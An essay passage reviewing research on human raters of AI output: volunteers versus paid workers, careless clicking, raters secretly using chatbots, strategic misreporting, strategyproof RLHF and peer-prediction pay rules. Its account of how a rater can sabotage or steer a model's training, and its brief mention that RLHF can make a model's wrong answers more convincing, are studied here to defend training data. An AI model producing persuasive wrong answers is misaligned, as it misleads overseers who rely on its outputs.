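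Workers in the discarded group may have been careless simply because they knew nobody would check their work. A lack of meaning seems a weaker explanation, because when workers rated the task afterwards, this group did not find it significantly less meaningful than those who had been told no purpose. Proofreaders also became less careful when Ho and colleagues promised them their base pay for finding a single mistake. Users who think a chatbot company ignores its thumbs-down button have a similar reason to click carelessly. Telling them how the company uses their ratings might make them more careful, even if it doesn't make them more altruistic.

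As in DellaVigna and Pope's keyboard experiment, an appeal to a good cause increased the amount people did. It is less clear whether such appeals also improve quality. In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (2011), Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues varied workers' pay and whether the task appeared to come from a charity or a company. Higher pay didn't improve accuracy, but workers were more accurate when they thought they were helping the charity. Pay and the charitable purpose also seemed to reinforce each other, which is the opposite of crowding out.

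The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Chandler and Kapelner compared a good cause with no stated cause, while Rogstadius and colleagues compared a good cause with a commercial one. Perhaps people take almost as much care for an unknown employer as for a charity, but less when they know a company will profit from their cheap work. If so, firms that sell chatbots are at a disadvantage because their raters usually know the work is commercial, and an inspiring introduction may not remove that disadvantage.

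### Appealing to people who already volunteer

An appeal may work differently on people who already volunteer. In *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang (2019) tested this on Zooniverse, the website that hosts Planet Hunters and many similar projects. They asked volunteers to answer six questions about photographs of grazing land in Kenya, such as whether there was green grass or an animal. Zooniverse emailed one of three invitations to each of 3,300 randomly chosen members, with 1,100 members per version. The first version was plain, the second added that the work would help advance "crowd science and machine-learning algorithms", and the third said that the work would save the researchers time and replace the hiring of student assistants.

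In total, 197 people took part, and their numbers did not differ significantly between the invitations. People who received the plain invitation answered every question correctly on 35% of the photographs. That share was 49% for those who read about advancing science and 45% for those who read about saving time, but only the first improvement was statistically significant.

People also classified fewer photographs when they knew more about the purpose. The plain group classified more than twice as many as the group that had read about saving time, and spent less time on each. The longer messages improved the average label, but the total number of accurate classifications was about the same in all three groups. Lyons and Zhang calculate that if the same averages held with 260 people per group, the plain invitation would have produced a significantly higher number of accurate classifications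 than the one about saving time.

Accuracy seemed to rise about as much with the message about saving a professor the cost of an assistant as with the one about science. Saving a professor money is not an inspiring cause, so the extra information may have mattered more than the appeal to altruism. It could have helped people decide whether the task suited them, or made them see that each answer counted.

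Lyons and Zhang can't tell whether the messages changed how people worked or which people took part. Fewer than half of the participants answered their survey. Among those who did, people who had read about saving time spent fewer hours a month on Zooniverse than the plain group and were less likely to have worked in science. If the respondents were typical, the message attracted people who were less experienced but seemed more accurate, so greater experience can't explain the improvement.

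A stated purpose led paid workers to label more images with little change in accuracy, but led volunteers to label fewer images more accurately. Volunteers had already chosen to help, so a clearer purpose may have led them to take each photograph more seriously. Paid workers could stop whenever the falling pay no longer seemed worth it, and the purpose gave them a reason to carry on. The Zooniverse result may also be partly chance, since each group had only about 65 people. The cancer experiment had more than ten times as many and assigned its messages after people had accepted the job, so it is the better guide to how an appeal would affect a company's existing raters. It suggests they would do more work with little change in accuracy.

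### Fewer people and slower work

Only 6% of the Zooniverse members Lyons and Zhang invited took part. Even that was high for the site, where they estimate that a typical project attracts less than 2% of members. Borromeo and Toyama's volunteers took 45 hours to label the student comments, while the paid workers took three. A developer who wants human judgments of a new model by the end of the week would have trouble relying on volunteers.

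Volunteers can also refuse tedious work. Washington and colleagues wanted raters to answer 31 questions about each child's behaviour. In pilot tests, volunteers wouldn't do this for several videos, so the researchers asked them only for the final verdict. Paid workers answered the questions, and none complained. Many evaluations of AI require similar patience, such as checking every citation in a long report. Volunteers may give an overall opinion of the report but leave the citations unchecked.

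Volunteers may also do more than a project wants. In *Understanding the complementary nature of paid and volunteer crowds for content creation* (2020), Flores-Saviaga, Granados and colleagues asked Twitter users who had posted about women's rights to suggest five keywords for a non-profit organisation. Only 38% of the volunteers' submissions contained exactly five, compared with 86% of those from paid workers, and the volunteers usually gave too many. This is a minor fault in writing, but a volunteer who ignores the instructions when rating and judges by different standards produces labels that a developer can't combine with the rest.

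### Who turns up

Volunteers often differ from the people who will use an AI system. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) surveyed nearly 11,000 volunteers who classified pictures of galaxies for the project of that name. The most common main reason they gave was wanting to contribute to scientific research. Of those who gave their gender as male or female, 82% were men. Among Americans, men aged 50 to 65 were especially overrepresented compared with internet users overall. Only about 6% of the project's members answered the main survey, so these results may partly reflect who answers surveys. But Gandhi and colleagues also cite research that found citizen-science volunteers to be overwhelmingly white and educated, while they describe Mechanical Turk workers as about as diverse as internet users in general.

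The gender balance of volunteers matters little when they classify galaxies, because men and women see the same shapes, but it matters much more when they say which chatbot answer they prefer. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women prefer the shorter of two answers. A group with equal numbers of men and women would split evenly, but one that is 82% male would choose the shorter answer 56% of the time. A developer with equal numbers of male and female users would then misjudge what they prefer, even if every rater were careful. It could correct the figure by giving women's votes more weight, but only if it knew each rater's gender and had enough women to represent the rest. Volunteer projects often avoid asking personal questions because people may leave.

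### Volunteers who want a particular answer

People who volunteer for a cause usually have opinions about it, and these can affect their work. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues also asked volunteers and paid workers to write slogans for Chicas Poderosas, an organisation that supports women in digital journalism. The volunteers' slogans were more original, but members of the organisation judged only 44% of them useful, compared with 89% of the paid workers' slogans. Many of the volunteers promoted women's rights in general. One volunteer's slogan, about cyborgs in purple glasses and getting more women into engineering, had nothing to do with journalism.

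Personal experience may also make judgments less accurate. In the autism study, volunteers with more affected relatives were slightly worse at recognising which children had autism, and when they said a child had it, they were slightly less likely to be right. Both correlations were weak, at about −0.2. Washington and colleagues think that parents may compare every child with their own. The volunteers with more affected relatives were probably among the most motivated people in the study, but their motivation didn't make them more accurate.

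A volunteer who judges AI may have stronger reasons than a paid worker to prefer one result. Someone who joined because they fear the technology may call a borderline answer dangerous, while someone who admires a company may excuse its model's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are dangerous. If worried volunteers catch 45 of those but also flag one in ten of the harmless answers, they will flag 140 answers, 95 of them false alarms. Adding more volunteers with the same worry would not reduce the share of false alarms.

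These volunteers might read every answer twice and report exactly what they believe, so their ratings would count as careful even though their opinions had influenced the result. Neither the time they spent nor their agreement with each other would reveal this bias. Hiding the model's name would prevent favouritism towards a company, but it wouldn't prevent bias from someone who wants to show that all chatbots are dangerous.

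## How do raters fake or shade their answers?

Some raters submit labels they don't believe, or click without forming an opinion. Some do this to finish faster, others to avoid trouble with whoever checks their work, and a few to change the model. A worried volunteer who flags harmless answers, however, may be giving an honest opinion.

### Random clicks and rules of thumb

Raters who are paid per task can earn fastest by clicking at random. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who would "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst answer.

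*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives one recent measure of careless work in preference labelling. Raters chose which of two chatbot answers they would rather receive, and the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because the rater left something incomplete, failed an attention check or behaved abnormally. That figure includes people who didn't finish, and it misses anyone who clicked carelessly but passed the checks.

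Raters who follow a rule of thumb are harder to catch because they do read something. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared answers to programming requests on seven qualities. Several later admitted that they had skimmed parts of the longest answers and used shortcuts to decide which was better.

Choosing the longer answer is a tempting shortcut because raters can see length at a glance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimates that about 66% of raters' above-chance preference for better legal answers was associated with length. For example, if raters chose the better answer 80% of the time, or 30 points above chance, about 20 of those points would be associated with length. The shortcut may explain much less of the preference, since a good legal answer often needs more words to cover unusual cases. Researchers could distinguish the shortcut from judgments of quality by including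 pairs in which the worse answer is longer.

### Guessing, copying and extra accounts

Raters who depend on a client's approval have a reason to predict what the client wants. If a company seems proud of its new, more personal chatbot, a rater may choose the more personal answer to be safe. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tried to prevent this with instructions that asked for an overall preference without suggesting that personalisation was good. There is little evidence on how common such guessing is, partly because a rater who guesses well gives the same answers as one who agrees with the client.

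Copying another rater saves time and makes the copier look better to an employer who treats agreement as a sign of quality. Someone with several accounts can collect several fees and make the accounts' ratings match. If five accounts judge each answer and one person controls three of them, that person can decide every majority vote.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found possible signs of people using several accounts when they ran a survey about drones on two platforms in 2025. On Mechanical Turk, 20 of 49 participants had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while none on Prolific did. People in the same building can have similar addresses, so this doesn't prove that anyone had several accounts, but the number is surprisingly high for a small sample from across the United States.

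Workers may also lie to get a job. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites research in which many Mechanical Turk workers lied about their demographics, experience or devices to get better-paid tasks. Workers are presumably more tempted to lie when a platform pays experts several times its ordinary rate.

### Handing the task to a chatbot

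A chatbot lets workers submit plausible answers with little effort. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to summarize medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers reused an older task because they already had summaries that people had written for it before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier to tell those summaries from ones ChatGPT wrote, then ran it on the workers' 46 new summaries.

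The classifier judged 21 of the new summaries more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 when the researchers required 98% confidence, so an estimated 33% to 46% were AI-written. Keystroke records supported this estimate. They showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier attributed all five to people. But the sample was tiny, and the task made using a chatbot unusually tempting because it is slow for a person and easy for a chatbot.

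A month later, a larger team got a similar estimate of about a third from 168 workers on Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then randomly assigned 720 more workers to versions of the task that discouraged AI use in different ways. Five of the nine versions were:

| Version of the task | AI use, by classifier | Workers who admitted it |
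|---|---|---|
| No request or obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Request to use "your own words" | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Direct request, with the abstract shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request, with copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

The direct request cut admissions of AI use by about four-fifths but the classifier's estimate of AI use by only about an eighth, so it may have led more workers to hide their AI use than to stop. Each version had only about 80 workers, so the figures for individual versions are uncertain, but across all nine versions the direct request and the obstacles reduced AI use.

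Preventing AI use did not necessarily produce better summaries. AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms, though they were also more alike. Among workers who seemed to have written their own summaries, those directly asked not to use AI kept fewer key terms.

### How common is it now?

The best recent evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had completed. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of the answer in 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

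The rate is probably so much lower than in 2023 because these records cover more than 127,000 studies, few of which tempted workers as much as summarising a medical abstract did. It may also be somewhat too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. But they studied only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may have raised the rate.

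Surveys can make the problem look larger because they usually ask whether someone has *ever* used AI. Stanford's business school reported that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used it in some of their survey work. When Sehgal and colleagues asked workers directly, only 11% said they had used AI on a study, and a method that hid individual answers gave 14%. Among the workers whose histories they examined, the figure was 68%.

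That last number is sensitive to small classifier errors. These workers made about 1,750 submissions each on average, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one submission in 1,000 could make many innocent people look like users. The same error would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the share of submissions flagged.

Xu and Malkin flagged 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific because they copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text into every written answer, or admitted using AI. The Prolific figure represents only four people, and there may be fewer people than accounts in the Mechanical Turk sample. Fully automated participation seems rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of several platforms in which only Mechanical Turk stood out, with 16% of its data apparently automated. Older scripted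 bots probably produced most of that data.

Xu and Malkin also tried to discourage AI use. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, none showed signs of doing so, but the difference from four in 50 could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

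### What this means for preference labels

Most of these studies asked for written answers, but many raters only have to choose between two responses. Choosing takes less work than writing, so these raters may have less reason to use a chatbot unless they must also explain their choice. Still, 53% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included a choice, rating or exact answer. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended questions, so it would miss a comparison made by a chatbot.

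People who use chatbots to write their answers may also be careless on multiple-choice questions. Only 67% of Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others. Every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered the check correctly, so the suspected AI users who failed it probably answered it themselves without reading properly.

AI help can improve a label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares ways of producing preference labels by their agreement rates. On objective questions, people working alone reached 81%, an AI alone 75%, and people checking an AI's work 87%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76%, 63% and 77%. A rater who secretly lets a chatbot decide therefore does more damage on subjective questions, while one who uses it to check a calculation may improve the label. Even then, the developer would wrongly believe it had an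 independent human judgment.

There is no reliable estimate of how many contractors who rate answers for AI companies use AI to do it. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and one told Cox that "tons" had been caught using AI. A contractor who lost their job for it said they had "felt no joy in the work", so poor motivation may be part of the reason, along with the wish to save time.

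### What fear of rejection does

The threat of losing pay can make people more careful. Ho and colleagues found that proofreaders did worse when their pay was guaranteed. But the threat works only if the employer can recognise bad work. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. Of the submissions known to have broken an explicit ban on AI, 60 had a payment decision, and researchers paid for all of them.

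Mercor, which recruits some of OpenAI's contractors, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Internal instructions tell reviewers to look for an overall pattern and not to use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Reviewers also must not tell raters what raised suspicion, because cheats could then hide it. This makes it hard for an innocent rater to answer the accusation.

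Some accusations are probably mistaken. Xu and Malkin had two people read the survey answers and judge which ones AI had written. One in five of the participants they suspected had not admitted to using AI, and their pasting records didn't suggest it either. OpenAI's reviewers also treat very fast work as a warning sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users typically took longer than other participants, though the difference was not statistically significant.

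A ban would cost many data workers far more than the fee for one task. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Survey respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations. The union campaigns for these workers, and the respondents may not be typical.

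Suppose a worker on that median pay earns $1 for a comparison. They think answer A is better, but see a 70% chance that the reviewer will prefer B. If each disagreement with the reviewer adds a 1% risk of losing four weeks' work, a disagreement costs the worker $17.40 on average. Choosing A therefore has an expected cost of $12.18, and choosing B has an expected cost of $5.22. Giving the answer they don't believe saves the worker about $7 on average, seven times the fee for the comparison.

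Reviewers would see high agreement and might conclude that the threat of rejection had made everyone more careful. To avoid this, an employer could reject work only for clear failures, such as missing an obvious factual error, and let raters defend unusual choices.

Time limits can add to the pressure. More than half of the surveyed workers whose employers set an expected time for each task said that time was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater with too little time may skim the answers to keep the job, even though they would prefer to read both.

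### Raters who want to move the model

Cox's contractor sometimes chose the worst answers in order to sabotage the models, but doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people rated the same prompts. Sabotage does more damage than random clicking. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A 80% of the time. If one rater in ten clicks at random, A's share falls to 77%. If that rater instead always picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%.

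A rater can also exaggerate a sincere opinion to move the result. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a user who rates an answer 0 or 10 to pull the average towards their real opinion. Suppose three of five raters think an answer deserves a 3 and the other two think it deserves a 7. Honest ratings average 4.6. If one of the two reports 10 instead of 7, the average rises to 5.2, which is closer to the 7 they believe is right.

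Everyone else has a similar reason to exaggerate, so the ratings could end up as three 0s and two 10s, with an average of 4. The developer would then know how many people were on each side, but not how strongly they felt. Using the middle rating instead of the average would remove the incentive here, because the middle rating is 3 whether the two supporters report 7 or 10.

Exaggeration can also work when raters compare answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF effectively ranks answers by *Borda count* when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record. A Borda count gives an answer a point each time a rater prefers it to another.

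Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two who favour B falsely rank C above A, A drops to 6 and B wins with 7.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) reports experiments in which two simulated groups wanted different things from a small language model, and a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. It proposes a system of payments to discourage this. But ordinary contractors seldom know how a developer combines their labels, and they may not care about the result. People who care about a model's politics or its maker have more reason to misreport, especially when their votes affect a public ranking.

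### The cost of ruling out lies

A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that several existing methods are not strategyproof. For one of them, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The rater does this by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which changes the model's behaviour on features that do matter.

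Preventing raters from shading their answers can also make the model much less useful to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, provide at most 1/*k* of the benefit of the best possible model, or a tenth with ten raters. Their proof treats training as an election and uses the theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. In the first case the other nine raters may get nothing they want, and in the second both options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

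These are worst cases, and the researchers propose a method that does better under extra assumptions. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, then takes the median for each feature, such as length or politeness. It allows for uncertainty by assuming the least favourable plausible estimate. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain halves when each rater judges four times as many comparisons. The method requires a model that can vary each feature independently, and the developer must know which rater supplied each label. Many preference datasets pool the labels, so the method could not use them as they are.

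*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies simpler strategyproof rules for people whose preferences are weighted sums of an answer's features. One settles each comparison by a separate majority vote. Another picks a rater at random and follows that person's choice. Neither rule uses information about how strongly raters feel, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

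Following the preference of a randomly chosen rater can leave the group worse off. Suppose nine people each gain 1 point of benefit from short answers, while one person loses 20 because they need detailed explanations. Long answers are better for the group overall, but a randomly chosen rater will prefer short ones nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much benefit this rule can lose. However, the loss was limited on four real datasets, including one in which 2,387 people compared chatbot answers.

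They also find that standard RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model will later face. This is consistent with the Borda example because their model chooses each answer in proportion to the votes for it. A developer whose model always gives the top-scoring answer would not have the same protection.

If the right answer later becomes known, a developer can give more weight to raters who have been accurate. In Hao and Duan's method, each rater states the probability that one answer is better and loses weight in proportion to the squared error. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%, so they can expect to keep more weight by being honest. Their 2026 version uses examples such as traffic reports, which road sensors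 can confirm, but most preference labels have no such check.

### Honest disagreement and poor instructions

Raters often change their answers even when they have no reason to lie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were especially unstable, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better". *Skywork-Reward-V2* also repeatedly found pairs that even trained raters could not judge confidently.

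Poor instructions can also produce labels that look careless. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of workers said their employers regularly gave them tasks without adequate training. Raters in *From Feelings to Metrics* had to judge answers on behalf of an imaginary user whose technical preferences they sometimes did not share or fully understand. Higher pay or the threat of a ban would not make that user's preferences clearer to them.

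An employer can look at where raters disagree to help work out why. Honest raters should disagree mostly on close comparisons, whereas random clickers also get easy ones wrong. Errors from a confusing instruction should cluster on the items it covers and become rarer once the employer explains it. Raters who shade their answers to please a reviewer should answer differently when a reviewer with different tastes takes over. Letting raters choose "about the same" gives them an honest alternative to guessing, provided the employer doesn't count it against them.

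## Can payment reward honesty when the right answer is unknown?

A company can only pay for accuracy if it knows the right answer, and for most comparisons between two chatbot responses nobody does. It can instead use *peer prediction*, a set of payment rules that score each rater against other raters' answers so that honest reporting pays best. Paying raters to agree, the most obvious approach, doesn't achieve this.

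### Paying for agreement

Suppose a company compares its new model (A) with its old one (B) and pays a rater $1 whenever their choice matches that of another rater picked at random. On one item, a rater spots a factual error in A's response and believes B's is better, but expects 70% of the other raters to miss the error and choose A. Reporting A then earns 70 cents on average and reporting B 30 cents, so honesty costs this rater an average of 40 cents.

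*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment rules and describes pay for agreement as a game of guessing what other raters will answer. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will write "lynx" if they expect nobody else to know the species. Similarly, a pharmacist who notices a dangerous drug interaction has a reason to ignore it if the other raters aren't pharmacists. Pay for agreement encourages honesty mainly among people who assume, rightly or wrongly, that most others think as they do.

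### Subtracting how common each answer is

A company can repair the rule by subtracting how common each answer is overall. Suppose raters choose A on 80% of all items and B on 20%. The rater who found the error can now expect these scores:

- **Reporting A:** 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10
- **Reporting B:** 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10

The rater can now expect to earn more by answering honestly, even though they still expect to be in the minority. Before reading the responses, they would have expected 80% of the others to choose A, but the error lowered that to 70%. They therefore expect B to be more popular than usual, though still less popular than A. The company can add a fixed fee so that nobody's pay falls below zero.

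This works only if the rater expects the others to answer honestly and wants to earn as much as possible on average. The company must also know each answer's overall share, and the raters must believe those figures. Whatever leads a rater to prefer an answer must also make them expect more support for it than usual. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) calls a version of this last assumption the self-predicting condition. Its payment rule divides by an answer's overall share instead of subtracting it.

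Persuasive mistakes can break this last assumption. If the new model's response is wrong but unusually convincing, the rater may expect 85% of the others to choose A. Reporting A then scores +0.05 and reporting B scores −0.05, so the honest report again scores lower. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's wrong answers harder to catch, so the rule could fail on the items where a developer most needs an honest answer.

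### Asking raters to predict each other

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum*, which doesn't require the company to know the overall shares. Each rater says which response is better, then predicts what share of raters will choose each one. Their score has two parts:

information score = ln(actual share who gave the rater's answer / average predicted share for that answer)

prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(rater's predicted share / actual share)

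The average in the information score is a geometric mean. The information score is positive when an answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Prelec's full formula multiplies the prediction score by a weight, which is 1 in this example:

| Raters who prefer | Share of raters | Share they predict for B | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
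|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 15% | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| B | 30% | 35% | +0.44 | −0.01 | +0.43 |

People who prefer B predict more support for it than people who prefer A do, because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others will think. A rater who prefers B should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate B, which would give B a positive information score. A rater who prefers A can reason the same way about A. In this example they turn out to be wrong, but they couldn't have known that when they answered.

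When the weight is 1, the group's scores add up to zero, according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). The company therefore knows its total bill in advance.

Prelec's original rule needs a large group, because it compares people's predictions of how the group will answer with the share who actually gave each answer. Few companies would pay dozens of people to judge every pair of responses, although later versions of the rule work with two or three. The theory also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the group will answer, and that people with the same opinion revise those beliefs in the same way. Lehmann points to published data in which people's starting beliefs often differed greatly.

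### Comparing answers across many items

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) found a way to avoid asking for predictions when each rater judges many items with two possible answers. For a pair of raters, their method works roughly like this:

1. Take an item that both people rated, and add a point if they gave the same answer.
2. Take another item from one rater and a different item from the other.
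3. Subtract a point if their answers to those two unrelated items are the same.

Subtracting the match rate on unrelated answers removes the agreement that would arise by chance, much as Cohen's kappa does. Suppose two raters each call 80% of chatbot answers safe and agree on 90% of the answers they both rate. Their ratings of unrelated answers match 68% of the time, so they average 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22 points. A rater who calls everything safe matches the other rater 80% of the time on both shared and unrelated answers, and so averages zero.

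*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended the method to questions with more than two answers. Under its rule, *correlated agreement*, raters can also earn points for different answers that tend to go together. For example, if one rater gives a response 4 out of 5 and another gives it 5, both may earn a point.

### When everyone agrees without looking

The rules that improve on simple pay for agreement make honesty an *equilibrium* if their assumptions hold, meaning that no rater can expect to earn more by lying if everyone else is honest. But these rules can also have equilibria in which nobody reads anything, as simple pay for agreement does. Under pay for agreement, raters who all choose A every time earn the full $1 per item, and anyone who chooses differently earns nothing.

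Subtracting how often each answer is given from the score for a match doesn't solve this if the company takes those frequencies from past data. If B made up 20% of past answers and everyone now reports B, they all match and score 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 an item. Honest raters who choose A 80% of the time and B 20% would average only 0.32, even if they always agreed. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, early peer-prediction rules had equilibria in which raters gave uninformative answers and earned more than they would by being honest.

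Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays nothing when all raters always give the same answer, because they agree just as often on unrelated items. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the rule still has a dishonest equilibrium that pays as much as honesty. For example, if every rater called safe answers unsafe and unsafe answers safe, their pay wouldn't change. Raters are unlikely to do that without planning it together.

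Shortcuts are a more realistic problem, because raters can use the same one without coordinating. Suppose everyone picks the longer response, which is A half the time. They agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated ones, so they average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Suppose instead that raters read carefully and each has an 80% chance of choosing the better response. They agree on 68% of shared items, so they average 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 points. Once most raters use length, a rater who switches to reading carefully will probably earn less.

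Raters who paste the responses into the same chatbot will also agree with each other. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) extends correlated agreement to allow for an outside source of answers such as a chatbot. In a simple version, the company runs the items through the chatbot, keeps only those on which it chose A, and applies the subtraction within that set. Raters who copied the chatbot answered A on all of those items, so they agree equally often on shared and unrelated ones and score zero. Careful raters can still earn points when they disagree with the chatbot on the same items as each other. The company could treat length the same way, but it has to guess which shortcut or chatbot raters are using.

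### What people did when paid this way

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. Almost 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk played a Halloween game. In each round, a group of players act as children visiting one of two houses, chosen with equal probability. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest is gummy bears. Each player secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player based on what they and the others said.

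Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of what the others had reported. They received $1 for finishing, plus their average pay per round. The researchers tried four payment rules:

| Payment rule | Expected pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all name the same candy | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player, with M&M's paying more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | In 46% of groups, everyone said M&M's |
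| Match one other player, with equal pay for both candies | $0.98 | $1.50 | In 36% of groups, everyone said gummy bears |
| Compare with three players; any one player gains by breaking a unanimous report | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group settled on honesty |
| Compare with three players; unanimous reports pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group settled on honesty |

Under the first two rules, no more than about one group in 20 settled on honesty. The last two rules discouraged players from all naming the same candy, as intended, but didn't make them honest. Under the last rule, players earned $0.57 a round on average, slightly more than honest groups could expect.

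Another 411 people played alone for a fixed $0.90 a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they would have earned the same by lying. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice for these players, while seeing a table of payments prompted the others to look for a better option. If so, a payment rule can stop people being honest by making them think strategically, even if they care about honesty as much as before.

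The experiment was a hard test for peer prediction. Players only had to report the candy on their screen, so honesty took no effort, whereas a rater on fixed pay can save several minutes by not reading two long responses. Players also had the same partners in every round, which made it easier to settle on a common answer. A rating company could change partners for every item and hide the other raters' answers. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either candy, and nobody told them that honesty could be an equilibrium.

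In a newer experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, good answers did take effort. People had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles the researchers had chosen. Before answering, they could do an extra unpaid task to see a marble drawn from that box. One group received a flat fee, another bet on the correct box, and a third used *peer betting*, in which people bet on how others will answer. The group betting on the correct box did the most extra tasks, followed by the peer betting group and then the flat-fee group. Seeing more marbles made people more accurate.

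That result is encouraging for rating work, where the main problem is often getting people to read. It's also unusually good evidence for a peer-based rule, because the researchers fully explained the payments without hinting that honesty was the best strategy. But everyone who drew a marble got the same kind of clue, and no shortcut could replace the draw. In a separate study, a similar betting rule made no difference to honesty.

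### Telling people that honesty pays

Prelec suggested that researchers tell people they will earn the most by being truthful, instead of explaining the truth serum's formula to them. Most experiments on the truth serum have done this, so they mainly test whether people respond to the promise. Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and concludes that it works.

In one experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people whose donations were real gave away 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would donate said 77%, but that fell to 47% when the researchers promised to reward truthful answers. In another experiment, 40% of people voted to fund a public good when the vote was real, and 81% did when it was hypothetical. Promising to reward truthful answers reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

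Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen (2011) tested 14 incentive schemes on online workers who rated content. Workers in the control group got 2.08 answers right on average. Two schemes that involved other workers' answers raised this by almost half an answer, a little over 20%. One of them used a description of the truth serum and produced more accurate answers than paying people according to how close they came to the truth.

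With 14 schemes, one or two could look successful by chance, but Lehmann describes the truth serum's advantage as highly significant. This advantage doesn't show that the formula itself worked, because workers could have responded to the promise alone. Thinking about how others would answer may also have led them to take a second look.

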